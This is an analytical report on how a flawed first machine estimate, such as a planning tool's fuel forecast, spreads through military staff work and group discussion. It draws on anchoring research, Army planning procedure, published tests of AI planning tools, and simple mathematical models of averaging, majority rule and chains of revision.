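# How a first machine estimate spreads through staff work and group discussion

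## What anchoring is and when following a machine's number is an error

Anchoring happens when a number that someone has already seen, called an anchor, pulls their estimate closer to it than the information in the number justifies. In the military, a staff is the officers and sections that prepare information, estimates and plans for a commander. Anchoring matters in their planning because they often begin with a figure from a computer, such as the fuel a brigade will burn, the hours a convoy needs or the strength of an enemy unit. Such a machine estimate can come from a simple planning calculator or from a language model, a program that produces text and figures in response to written requests.

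Suppose the figure is wrong. Officers in other sections build on it, brief it and revise it, and several of them later discuss it as a group. That discussion may reduce the error, leave it in place or increase it.

An officer can be right to move towards the computer's figure, because a calculator with good data will often be more accurate than a hurried human guess. Anchoring is only the movement beyond what the figure's accuracy justifies, and measuring it requires a benchmark for how far the officer should have moved.

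### The wheel-of-fortune experiment

The classic demonstration of anchoring used a number that carried no information about the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, an article in a student journal, they had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then gave their own estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce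 the effect.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted the result upward by far too little.

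Two further findings in the 1974 paper concern planning. People overestimate the chance that a whole series of steps will succeed because they start from the chance of a single step. If seven steps each have a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48 per cent. People also make ranges too narrow because they start from their best estimate and move outwards too little. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30 per cent of true values fell outside ranges that were meant to contain 98 per cent of them. A staff that adds a margin for error to a machine estimate could make the margin too narrow in the same way.

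Anchoring affects professionals' judgments as well as students' answers to trivia questions. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, cite earlier experiments in which random or uninformative numbers biased judges' decisions and experts' estimates of house prices.

### Why estimates stay close to the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. The psychologists Epley and Gilovich later described this adjustment as a repeated test. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, shifts it if it is not, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Since a range of values around the truth looks plausible, the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor.

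A rival explanation attributes anchoring to memory. Mussweiler and Strack developed it in the 1990s and called it selective accessibility. They argued that people who are asked "higher or lower than 65?" test whether the answer might be 65. This brings to mind facts that fit a high value, and those facts then influence the estimate. On this account, an intelligence officer who has just read that an enemy unit has 900 men would recall reports of long columns more readily than reports of empty camps.

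For some years psychologists used adjustment to explain the effect of anchors that people generate themselves, and selective memory to explain the effect of anchors that an experimenter supplies. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, for example, might start from 0°C and adjust. Later researchers dropped this division, and attempts to reproduce central results of the memory account failed. Röseler and colleagues regard that account as falsified.

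Their own experiments then tested whether people adjust step by step from the anchor towards the truth. If they do, cutting them short should leave their estimates nearer the anchor. The team ran four studies with 898 participants and fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave roughly double or half the true length. A time limit cut the median working time from 266 seconds to 124. The anchors had a very large effect, but the time limit barely changed it. Estimates under high and low anchors lay 1,629 km apart with the limit and 1,507 km apart without it, and the gap between those two figures was well within chance. In another study, 368 people answered classic anchoring questions in about four seconds or about ten. Anchoring was strong at both speeds, and haste had no detectable effect.

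In the remaining two studies, people answered in a different way, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. In one, people clicked on a visual scale to mark the distance between two cities, and on average they moved so far from the anchor that they passed the true distance. In the other, people chose between two possible counts of letters and were not significantly pulled toward the anchor. Across all four studies the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

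The letter-counting study recruited only 60 of the planned 100 people. The adjustment theory also never specifies how long a step takes, so a defender can always propose a faster process. Even so, the pooled interval allows for only a small effect. Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not move away from an anchor in one direction only, and they suggest a revised model in which people go back and forth. For a staff, this means another minute of thought is unlikely to remove the anchor's pull. The findings apply less clearly to an officer who has an afternoon and can look up consumption tables, because participants worked for seconds or minutes and were not supposed to look anything up.

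Newer work looks at what makes a given adjustment feel acceptable. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of the effect to a dislike of extreme adjustments. Its experiments used the last digit of participants' phone numbers, which participants could see was random, to vary how extreme an adjustment seemed. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) ties the size of the effect to the range of values that a person finds plausible. Someone who always corrects halfway from the edge of that range to its middle would, with a range of 40 to 80, estimate 70 after a high anchor and 50 after a low one. With a range of 50 to 70, the estimates would be 65 and 55. Doubling the width of the range therefore doubles the gap between the estimates. A machine estimate should thus influence officers most when they know least, which is probably also when they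 most want one.

### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, supplied the method that many later experiments follow. A calibration group first answers the questions without an anchor. The researchers then show each new participant either the 15th percentile of those answers as a low anchor or the 85th as a high anchor.

The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates under the high and low anchors, divided by the distance between the anchors. Let one group of officers see an anchor of 80 and another an anchor of 20, and let their median estimates be 56 and 38:

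anchoring index = (56 − 38) / (80 − 20) = 18 / 60 = 0.30

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the United Nations question, the index is 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

To pool many questions with different units, such as litres, hours and head counts, researchers use the anchor effectiveness index. It converts each estimate to a percentile of the calibration group's answers and measures how many percentile points the estimate lies from the unanchored median, in the direction of the anchor. An answer at the 70th percentile scores 20 if the person saw the high anchor, and an answer at the 40th scores 10 if the person saw the low one. A negative score means the estimate is on the opposite side of the median from the anchor.

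Both indices need an experimenter who controls which number people see. A real headquarters usually has one machine estimate, which everyone has seen, and no calibration group.

Weight of advice suits a situation with a single outside figure, provided that the person has written down an estimate before seeing it. It is the share of the distance from one's own first estimate to the adviser's figure that one then moves:

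weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's figure − first estimate)

An officer who starts at 120,000 litres, sees 100,000 from the calculator and settles on 110,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Röseler and colleagues note that in studies of advice, people typically give too little weight to what others tell them, which is called egocentric discounting. Anchoring studies seem to conflict with this, because they find that even a number from a spun wheel can influence people's estimates. But the designs differ. Participants in a typical anchoring experiment have no first estimate of their own to defend, and neither does an officer who opens the planning software before thinking about the problem.

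### How much weight a machine estimate deserves

A number from a wheel of fortune deserves no weight, so any movement towards it is an error. A machine estimate usually carries information, so it usually deserves some weight. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for this in their 1974 paper, where they described adjustment from an anchor as a method people use when a relevant value is available, and called such shortcuts "usually effective".

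Statistics gives the right weight in a simple case. Take a calculator whose fuel estimates have errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical miss) of 5,000 litres, and an officer whose own estimates have one of 10,000. Assume that both are right on average and that their errors are independent, so that a miss by one tells nothing about a miss by the other. If the machine's figure gets weight w and the officer's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

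w² × 5,000² + (1 − w)² × 10,000²

This is smallest when each figure's weight is proportional to one over its squared standard deviation. The calculator's standard deviation is half the officer's, so its figure gets four times the weight, 0.8 against 0.2. With 100,000 litres from the calculator and 120,000 from the officer, the best combined estimate is 104,000. Its standard deviation is about 4,500 litres, a little lower than the calculator's alone. Weighting the two figures equally would raise the standard deviation to about 5,600 litres, which is worse than using the calculator's figure alone.

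So an officer who moves four-fifths of the way to the calculator's figure adjusts as much as the evidence warrants, and an observer would be wrong to diagnose anchoring from the resulting weight of advice of 0.8. An officer who moved to 101,000 litres, a weight of 0.95, would have relied too much on the calculator, and one who stopped at 110,000 would have made too little use of its information.

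The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the officer worked from the same road data as the calculator, their errors will tend to be in the same direction. Once the correlation between those errors reaches 0.5, the officer's figure in this example should get no weight, because it adds nothing to the calculator's.

Using the machine's number becomes an error in two ways. The first is overweighting. If the same calculator, built on peacetime consumption, is used in mountain fighting, where its standard deviation is 20,000 litres, the right weight for it drops to 0.2. An officer who still gives it 0.8 produces estimates with a standard deviation of about 16,000 litres, against 10,000 for an officer who never saw the machine's number. The weight of advice is 0.8 in both settings, so one can tell good use from bad only by knowing how accurate the machine is in the conditions at hand.

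The other error is double counting, which happens when the machine's number is also part of other people's estimates. If the supply officer has combined the two figures correctly and reports 104,000 litres, the chief of staff sees 100,000 on the screen and 104,000 in the report, takes them for two sources that nearly agree, and grows more confident. But the officer's figure is based mostly on the calculator's. Each person may have weighed the evidence in a way that seemed sensible to them. The mistake is treating the figures as independent, and it can compound as more people join in.

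### Discussion and spread

When several officers who have seen the same number agree on one figure, that figure should be compared with the ones they would have given alone. The group has dampened the bias if its figure is less biased towards the anchor than those separate figures, retained it if equally biased, and amplified it if more biased. If officers working alone show an anchoring index of 0.30, a group index of 0.15 is dampening and one of 0.45 is amplification. When the machine estimate is informative, only reliance beyond the justified weight counts as bias, so a group that cuts its reliance on a good calculator from 0.8 to 0.4 has merely discarded evidence.

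Simple averaging would produce retention. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but if all the members have drifted towards the same anchor, their average has drifted as well. To dampen this shared error, a group has to do something more, such as hear out a member with independent knowledge. Meub and Proeger, in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, found dampening on factual questions and retention elsewhere.

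Spread along a planning chain, the sequence of people and documents through which an estimate passes, differs from all three. It occurs when the error in a first figure turns up in later figures, and it doesn't require discussion. A clerk who copies the fuel estimate into a movement table has spread it. A meeting may halve the effect of a bad number, but the remaining error can still pass into every document that uses the agreed figure as its baseline, the starting figure that later estimates adjust. A meeting may also amplify an error that goes no further, because the next section calculates its requirement afresh from vehicle counts and distances.

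## How a computed number moves through a military staff

US Army headquarters turn a mission into orders through the seven-step military decision-making process. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists the steps as receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action (alternative ways of carrying out the mission), analysis of those courses of action, comparison, approval, and the production and handover of orders. A number that a computer produces in an early step can reach every later step.

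Suppose a brigade is preparing a ten-day operation and its supply officer forecasts fuel use with a planning tool. The tool estimates 50,000 litres a day, but the brigade will burn 65,000.

### From the tool to the running estimate

The supply section receives the figure first. During mission analysis, every staff section works out what the mission demands in its own field and records the results in its running estimate, an assessment it should keep current throughout the operation. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, reproduces a template for the running estimate from the 2022 edition of the Army's planning manual, which the Army reissued in 2024. The template has headings for facts and assumptions, available resources, and the gap between requirements and capabilities. It has no line for the tool that produced a figure or for the range in which the true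 value probably lies. An officer can write "average consumption, dry roads" under assumptions, but the form will look complete even if the officer leaves that out.

A figure's label can also change from assumption to fact as the figure moves between headquarters. Older Army logistics training has subordinate planners treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts. If a division assumes a consumption rate, its brigades can therefore treat that rate as a fact although nobody has checked it.

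The tools rest on assumptions that a single output figure doesn't show. Barron (2025), in *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, describes several from her work training supply staffs at Fort Irwin, where the Army's brigades rehearse for war. The Quick Logistics Estimation Tool is a spreadsheet that contains each type of unit's standard equipment and the Army's approved planning factors, such as how much fuel a unit uses under given conditions. Its forecasts tend to be too high because it counts all the equipment as present, working and in use. For some supplies, the user then chooses minimum, average or maximum consumption. The brigade's underestimate could easily have come from the officer choosing "average" for an operation that turned out to be much harder.

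A second tool may be a weaker check than it seems. The Operational Logistics Planner, which the Army designed for larger headquarters, uses the same planning factors as the spreadsheet. *How Data Analytics Will Improve Logistics Planning* (Schwartz, McConnell and Parlier, 2019) describes another workbook whose factors also match. It adds that the Army had almost no data on how climate changes the consumption of anything except water. If jungle tracks double a truck's fuel use, all these tools could underestimate the fuel needed. When a brigade and a division use different tools and get nearly the same answer, the agreement mostly shows that the tools share a database.

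According to the U.S. Army's *Operational Logistics Planner for a Leaner, More Capable Expeditionary Army*, the branch that maintains these data also supplies them to the armed services' joint planning system and for the calculations behind the Army's mix of support units. Those calculations inform the Army's budget.

### From the running estimate to the order

When planners develop courses of action, they need the fuel figure to see which ones the brigade can support. A figure that is too low lets through a plan that the true figure would have ruled out. The planners can question the number, but the supply section is responsible for it and would normally be the one to change it.

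The staff has its best chance to test the number in the fourth step, course-of-action analysis, which is usually a war game where the sections talk through the operation event by event. Someone who knows the roads might ask whether the tool allowed for them. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the standard tools are little help here because they forecast demand but cannot find bottlenecks in the supply network or assess its risks.

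At approval, the commander may not see the 50,000-litre fuel figure. Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs bury commanders in raw data, such as quantities of supplies, and want them to brief conclusions and recommendations first. In their example, if 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the commander needs the nine, and the staff should show the other numbers only when asked. This is sensible advice for a busy commander, but it means that information about the source of the fuel figure stays in the supply section unless someone asks for it. The commander may hear that the brigade can sustain the attack for ten days, along with a statement of risk. That statement can include uncertainty about fuel if the supply officer knew that the figure was shaky.

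In a division, more officers then work on the plan. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) describes a plans cell that works on the fight after next, a future operations cell that prepares the next fight, and a current operations cell that controls the present one. The plans cell lays out the operation day by day in a table called a synchronization matrix. Future operations turns this into an execution matrix, often in two-hour blocks, and publishes the order. A fuel convoy that was due "on day three" now has a slot from 06:00 to 08:00. The timing is now more precise, but the fuel estimate behind it is as uncertain as before.

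Observers from the Mission Command Training Program, which runs the Army's large headquarters exercises, found that this handover typically means putting digital files in a folder. A future operations planner then compiles the files, fills in some blanks and publishes them. The observers recommend a face-to-face briefing, partly because a team that has not worked on the plan will ask questions that the plan's creators no longer think of. They also report that in most exercises divisions skip course-of-action analysis, the step most likely to expose a bad fuel figure. Their paper gives no counts, and trainers tend to write about what goes wrong, but it describes how staffs work under time pressure better than the manuals do.

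### What the error does to convoys and the timetable

In this example, each fuel truck carries 10,000 litres and makes one trip a day. The brigade has a reserve of 100,000 litres, and its trucks load one at a time, taking 20 minutes each.

| | Plan based on 50,000 litres a day | Actual need at 65,000 litres a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for ten days | 500,000 litres | 650,000 litres |
| Trucks | 5 | 7 |
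| Loading time | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Time the reserve would last alone | 2 days | about 1.5 days |

The exact requirement is 6.5 trucks, which rounds up to seven. With five, deliveries fall 15,000 litres short every day, or 150,000 litres (fifteen truckloads) over ten days.

The vehicles keep moving for most of that time because the reserve covers the daily gap for 100,000 / 15,000 = 6.7 days. The first vehicles go without fuel on day seven. Until then, the commander could hear that the reserve holds two days of supply, when even a full reserve holds only a day and a half.

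Adding two trucks on day seven may not fix the problem. If loading starts at 04:00, five trucks are ready at 05:40 and can use a road slot that opens at 06:00. Seven trucks are not ready until 06:20, so they miss the slot unless loading starts earlier, and another unit may have the road next. The staff now needs more trucks and drivers, perhaps a larger escort, and a new movement table, even though the officers who prepared the original table made no mistake in it.

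An overestimate also wastes trucks and soldiers' time. In Barron's example, three battalions each request 5,000 gallons of fuel that they have no room to store. The brigade passes the requests on and asks the division for more than 15,000 gallons, or about 57,000 litres. That puts four large tankers and eight soldiers on the road unnecessarily. Each battalion's support company also sends out an extra fuel truck with two soldiers, who lose time for rest and maintenance. A phone call from the battalion supply officer to the companies would have prevented this.

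Some errors do not spread this way, because trucks come in whole numbers. Any estimate above 60,000 and up to 70,000 litres leads to seven trucks, so a wrong estimate of 61,000 would not change the truck plan. The estimate of 50,000 is unlucky because it fills five trucks exactly, with no spare capacity. Even a 10 per cent safety margin would raise the requirement only to 55,000 litres. Six trucks would then deliver 60,000 litres a day, still 5,000 too few.

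### Arithmetic and judgement

So far, the error has spread only through arithmetic. The staff divided the daily requirement by the capacity of a truck, multiplied the number of trucks by the loading time and fitted the result to the road. An unbiased staff would have produced the same plan from the same input, so training officers to recognise anchoring would not have changed it.

The error can also persist through human judgement. Suppose that by the evening of day five the supply officer has five reports, all showing consumption near 65,000 litres. The evidence now supports a forecast close to 65,000, but the officer still thinks of 50,000 as normal and of the past week as unusually hard. The officer raises the forecast only to 57,500, which is an example of anchoring. A similar revision after one day could have been reasonable, because a single day's fighting may not be typical.

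The two routes combine. The officer's judgement leaves half of the original error in the forecast, and the arithmetic carries that half into the truck plan. At 57,500 litres, the brigade gets six trucks, which deliver 60,000 and leave it 5,000 litres a day short. Rounding up to whole trucks happens to reduce the shortfall to a third of what it was.

Outdated copies of a figure and officers who revise their estimates too little call for different remedies. If the convoy table is a spreadsheet linked to the fuel forecast, correcting one cell corrects the table. If someone has typed the result into a briefing slide, an order and a road schedule, the staff has to find every copy. Better links between documents don't help an officer who revises too little, who needs an estimate from someone who has not seen the machine's figure, or at least the habit of estimating from recent consumption before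 looking at the old forecast.

It is often hard to tell afterwards how an error spread. If a later plan still contains 50,000 litres, a clerk may have copied the figure, or an experienced officer may have considered other evidence and kept it. Only a record of what each person knew at the time could show which happened.

### Where the procedure calls for a new estimate

The Army's procedure gives the staff several chances to catch the error. The most direct is the logistics status report, which goes from company to battalion, brigade and division. It shows what a unit has on hand and what it will need over the next 72 hours. In Barron's account, a battalion's supply officer must compare each company's report with the battalion's own forecast and call the company if the two do not match. The staff must also compare the forecast with what units consumed over the previous 24 hours. If the forecast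 is repeatedly wrong, the staff should change its planning factors.

This would work well in the fuel example. A brigade sends its requests to the division 48 to 72 hours ahead and can refine them 24 to 48 hours ahead. It could therefore use consumption on day one to correct the delivery for day three, when the shortfall is only 30,000 litres and the reserve can easily cover it.

However, the check is circular, because the staff uses forecasts to validate reports and reports to validate forecasts. If a company reports that its stock has dropped faster than the tool predicted, the supply officer has to decide whether the report or the forecast is wrong. Someone who trusts the tool will suspect a counting error. Barron's answer is to ask the company what it actually has, which settles the question with evidence from outside the forecast.

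In practice, the reports are often poor. Barron describes platoons that run out of time to count their supplies and write "No change", and staffs that add up the reports from below and forward the total without analysing it. Inconsistent definitions also cause errors. A freshly refuelled battalion of tanks and infantry carries more than 24,000 gallons (about 91,000 litres) in its vehicles, and a brigade that counts this fuel in one report but omits it in the next will have little idea how much it burned. The U.S. Army's *Data-Informed Decisions Enable Operational Energy* notes that the Army lacks high-level tracking and forecasting, and proposes building commercial software and hardware into military equipment to track burn rates.

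A division has further chances to reconsider a figure. The future operations cell should use new reports and updated running estimates to confirm or reject the plans cell's assumptions. Staff leaders also meet in an assessment working group to discuss where the operation stands, where it should stand and what needs to change. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) publishes a guide, shared with the other services, on building such assessments into planning and execution. These checks need current estimates, but many staffs put their running estimates away after mission analysis, according to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), an article for practising officers.

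Most of these checks start from the existing figure, so they can expose a wrong forecast but leave the officer who corrects it open to anchoring. Calculating the requirement by hand comes closer to a fresh estimate. Barron recommends this as the main method for battalions and smaller units, which can multiply their own vehicle numbers by published rates without a computer or a network. A hand calculation protects against a faulty tool or a wrong vehicle list, but a wrong published rate would affect both it and the computed figure.

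Coordination can also remove useful disagreement. In a brigade, the supply officer and the support operations office, which arranges deliveries, each forecast requirements. Barron wants them to resolve any conflict before either contacts the division, since contradictory requests could disrupt deliveries. The division then receives only the agreed number. If the two offices began at 52,000 and 68,000 litres, the division does not see that gap, which would have been the clearest available sign that the number was uncertain.

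### AI tools and their published tests

Most of the tools so far are spreadsheets and calculators that apply fixed rates, but since 2025 the US military has given its staffs much wider access to AI. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reported that it was available to all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The platform first offered Google's Gemini models, and ChatGPT and Grok followed in September 2026, according to a notice from the Air Force's Personnel Center. By then, defence officials had used it to create 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The platform had 1.5 million users in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*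 (2026). These figures cover general use, from contracting to correspondence, and do not show how often a staff takes a planning figure from the platform.

More specialised systems make forecasts directly. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes fuel for the armed forces, has a machine-learning system called PLUTO that forecasts consumption risks and optimises stocks.

The most detailed published test results come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software companies and military operators work on the same simulated problems. Air University reports that in the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as humans. For one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A large share of that tool's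 errors therefore had the same cause, which comparing hundreds of its solutions with each other might not have revealed.

The third experiment, in autumn 2025, tested complete courses of action. Henley gives the Air Force's results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the courses of action from the best of them were viable and tactically valid. Human operators typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action met the same standard.

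Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons why the comparison between the tools and the human operators is less one-sided than it looks. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and replaced the networks and data they knew with unclassified stand-ins. The company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and guidance documents in advance so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational planning, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's own framework.

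The operators' comments matter at least as much as the scores for understanding how errors spread. One lieutenant told the Air Force that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the team "a solid starting point to build from", which describes a baseline. The experiment measured the quality of courses of action as the tool or the human team delivered them. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether operators who built on a flawed course of action found its flaws, or what happened to the flaws they missed.

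A case published by the US Army War College comes closer. The college tested Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI, in several war games. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a May 2025 game, Donovan could not calculate and would guess movement times from its data. Such a figure is harder to correct than one from a spreadsheet because there is no working to inspect. If the supply officer's 50,000 litres had come from such a guess, a commander who asked to see the calculation would have learned nothing useful.

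In another game, on 18 July 2025, one team could consult Donovan during an early phase and immediately asked it for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it and noticed the problem only after thirty minutes. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The researchers concluded that the first recommendation had anchored the team, delayed its corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

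This is a plausible example of anchoring, but it cannot establish the cause. The article reports no comparison with similar teams that planned without Donovan, and such teams also overlook resource limits. The article describes its evidence as anecdotal. The system ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model could produce fewer mistaken plans, but it could also make them more convincing.

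The same article describes an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which student strategists used Donovan while preparing a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, but it was also missing from the scenario and from the students' own papers, so the students may well have overlooked it without Donovan's influence.

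None of these accounts of the third DASH experiment or the War College games traces a wrong output through a staff's later documents, from running estimate to order to supply request. The July team's error came to light during the game, before it could reach another headquarters. A paper hosted by Scale AI describes experiments with AI in wargaming as "weakly instrumented" and short on comparative evidence, even though its publisher has strong commercial reasons to be positive.

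## Mathematical models of group discussion and successive revision

Even without records that follow a wrong figure through a staff, one can calculate how much of its error would remain under given assumptions. The calculation needs one rule for how far each person moves towards a figure they have seen, and another for how a meeting or a series of offices combines several figures into one. The example here is again the brigade whose planning tool forecasts 50,000 litres of fuel a day, but which will burn 65,000.

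### Averaging

Five officers meet to discuss the forecast. Each has a private reading of the evidence, such as past consumption or the state of the roads. Assume that these readings are right on average, that they have a standard deviation of 8,000 litres and that their errors are independent. Each officer has also seen the machine estimate and gives it half the weight:

officer's estimate = 0.5 × 50,000 + 0.5 × own reading

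The estimates then centre on 57,500 litres, which is 7,500 too low. Their standard deviation is 4,000, because each officer's reading has only half the weight. If the group adopts the mean of the five estimates, the standard deviation falls to 4,000 / √5, or about 1,800. But the mean retains the shared error and is still 7,500 too low on average, as it would be with fifty officers.

The officers will also seem to confirm each other. The gap between the highest and lowest of their five estimates will average about 9,300 litres, compared with 18,600 if nobody had seen the machine estimate. A chief of staff who knew the usual scatter of such estimates and treated these five as independent would put a 95 per cent range of roughly 54,000 to 61,000 litres around their mean, and the true figure lies well outside that range.

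An anchor can make individual estimates only slightly worse and still remove most of the benefit of a meeting. An officer who ignores the machine's estimate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8,000 litres, and one who gives it half weight has an error of 8,500. The mean of five officers' estimates has a typical error of 3,600 litres if they all ignore the machine and 7,700 if they all give it half weight, because the anchor replaces much of their independent error with a shared error that averaging doesn't reduce.

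After seeing the machine estimate, a group is more likely than an individual officer to order too few trucks, even though their bias in litres is the same. The brigade needs seven trucks, and any estimate of 60,000 litres or less leads to an order of six or fewer. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 73 per cent of individual officers would order too few. A group that averages its estimates first would do so 92 per cent of the time, because its mean is usually close to 57,500 litres. Without the machine estimate, averaging would cut the chance of ordering too few from 27 per cent to 8.

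### Choosing between figures

Many groups choose one of their members' figures instead of averaging them. In 1973 the psychologist J. H. Davis proposed a general model of this in *Group decision and social interaction*. His social decision scheme is a table with a row for each possible initial split of opinion, such as three officers for one figure and two for another. Each row gives the probability that the group will end up with each figure. Anyone who knows how often individuals favour the wrong figure can calculate how often each split will occur, and then use the table to calculate how often groups will choose wrongly.

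Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used this method to examine when groups are more biased than individuals. The table below applies the rules they discuss, plus one more in the last row, to five officers who each independently adopt either the wrong figure or the right one.

| How the group settles on a figure | Probability of a wrong group figure if each officer is wrong with probability 0.6 | The same if each officer is wrong with probability 0.4 |
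|---|---|---|
| It follows a member picked at random | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The majority wins | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Each figure with at least one supporter is equally likely to win | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| One correct member persuades the rest | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Two correct members together persuade the rest | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| One member with the wrong figure persuades the rest | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Majority rule strengthens whichever view is already more common, so it amplifies an error in the machine estimate if most officers have adopted the estimate and dampens it if most have not. This effect is stronger in larger groups. If each of eleven officers independently has a 0.6 probability of adopting the estimate, the group adopts it with probability 0.75.

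The same difference between individuals can therefore grow or shrink in discussion. Suppose that seeing a low machine estimate, instead of a high one, raises the share of officers who think five trucks are enough by ten percentage points. If the share rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the chance that most members of a five-person group hold that view rises by 19 points. If the share rises from 5 to 15 per cent, that chance rises by only 2.5 points. An experimenter could find that discussion amplifies the estimate's effect on one question and dampens it on another, even though the officers were equally susceptible on both.

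Kerr and colleagues use this reasoning to reinterpret an experiment that seemed to show discussion correcting a bias. Kaplan and Miller (1978) had mock jurors judge a case in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Jurors found the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan argued that jurors had talked mostly about the evidence, which diluted their irrelevant reactions. However, the evidence in these cases pointed strongly towards guilt or innocence. Majority rule pushes already lopsided opinion further towards the extreme, which would have removed the difference without any juror correcting a bias.

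On a continuous scale, the effect of majority rule depends on how opinions are distributed. Kerr and colleagues note that opinions very often tail off to one side of the most popular answer. Majority rule then tends to pull the mean towards that answer, which can amplify a bias just as it does with two options. If opinions are spread symmetrically, majority rule narrows the spread but leaves the mean unchanged. In that case, the officers could retain the error when they discuss litres and amplify it when they vote on trucks.

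#### When one correct member is enough

A lone officer with the right answer can greatly affect the group's decision if the others recognise that it is right. Kerr and colleagues take the conditions for this from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin. The members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information to find the right one, and be able to recognise it when they hear it. The person who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Arithmetic problems often meet these conditions. For example, an officer who notices that the tool has left out a battalion can settle the matter by showing the others the vehicle list. The majority is more likely to prevail against an officer who thinks the roads will be worse than the tool assumes, because that officer has no equally conclusive evidence.

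The group's way of judging answers can also be wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins, cited by Kerr and colleagues, people working alone and then in groups of four rated the likelihood of events. Many made the conjunction error of rating two events together as more likely than one of the two by itself. When only one of the four members had made the error alone, the group still made it in 58 per cent of 65 cases. When two had, the group made it in 69 per cent of 166 cases. The wrong answer was apparently easier to defend. A machine estimate would have the same advantage in a staff that accepts "the approved tool gives this figure" as proof.

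Kerr and colleagues report that majority rule has the widest experimental support of the schemes they consider, particularly for questions without a demonstrable answer. But they reviewed fewer than 30 experiments, covering 15 kinds of bias, and found no general pattern. None of those experiments covered anchoring. Later researchers ran most of the experiments on anchoring in groups.

### A chain of offices

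In a planning chain, the offices handle the figure one after another. Let each office make an estimate of its own and move the figure it has received 30 per cent of the way towards it. If the offices' own estimates are right on average and owe nothing to the machine, 70 per cent of the error remains after each office. After four offices, the remaining share is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The original error of 15,000 litres has shrunk to about 3,600.

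The result changes if the offices' own estimates are not fully independent. An office may calculate its own figure with the same planning factors as the original tool, or start from an old briefing that used the tool's output. Suppose that half the original error, 7,500 litres, is already in every office's own estimate. Each office then passes on

new error = 0.7 × error received + 0.3 × 7,500

| Number of offices | Error left if the offices' own estimates are independent (litres) | Error left if they already contain half the error (litres) |
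|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 12,750 |
| 2 | 7,350 | 11,175 |
| 3 | 5,145 | 10,073 |
| 4 | 3,602 | 9,301 |
| 10 | 424 | 7,712 |

After four offices, 62 per cent of the error remains. The share left after n offices is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ, which falls towards a half but never below it. Adding offices only brings the figure closer to what the offices believe, which is itself 7,500 litres too low.

An independent source helps the offices more than larger revisions do, because larger revisions cannot remove an error that their own estimates share. If four offices with independent estimates each moved 60 per cent of the way towards their own figure, the remaining error would fall from 24 per cent to less than 3. If their estimates contained half the original error, 51 per cent would still remain.

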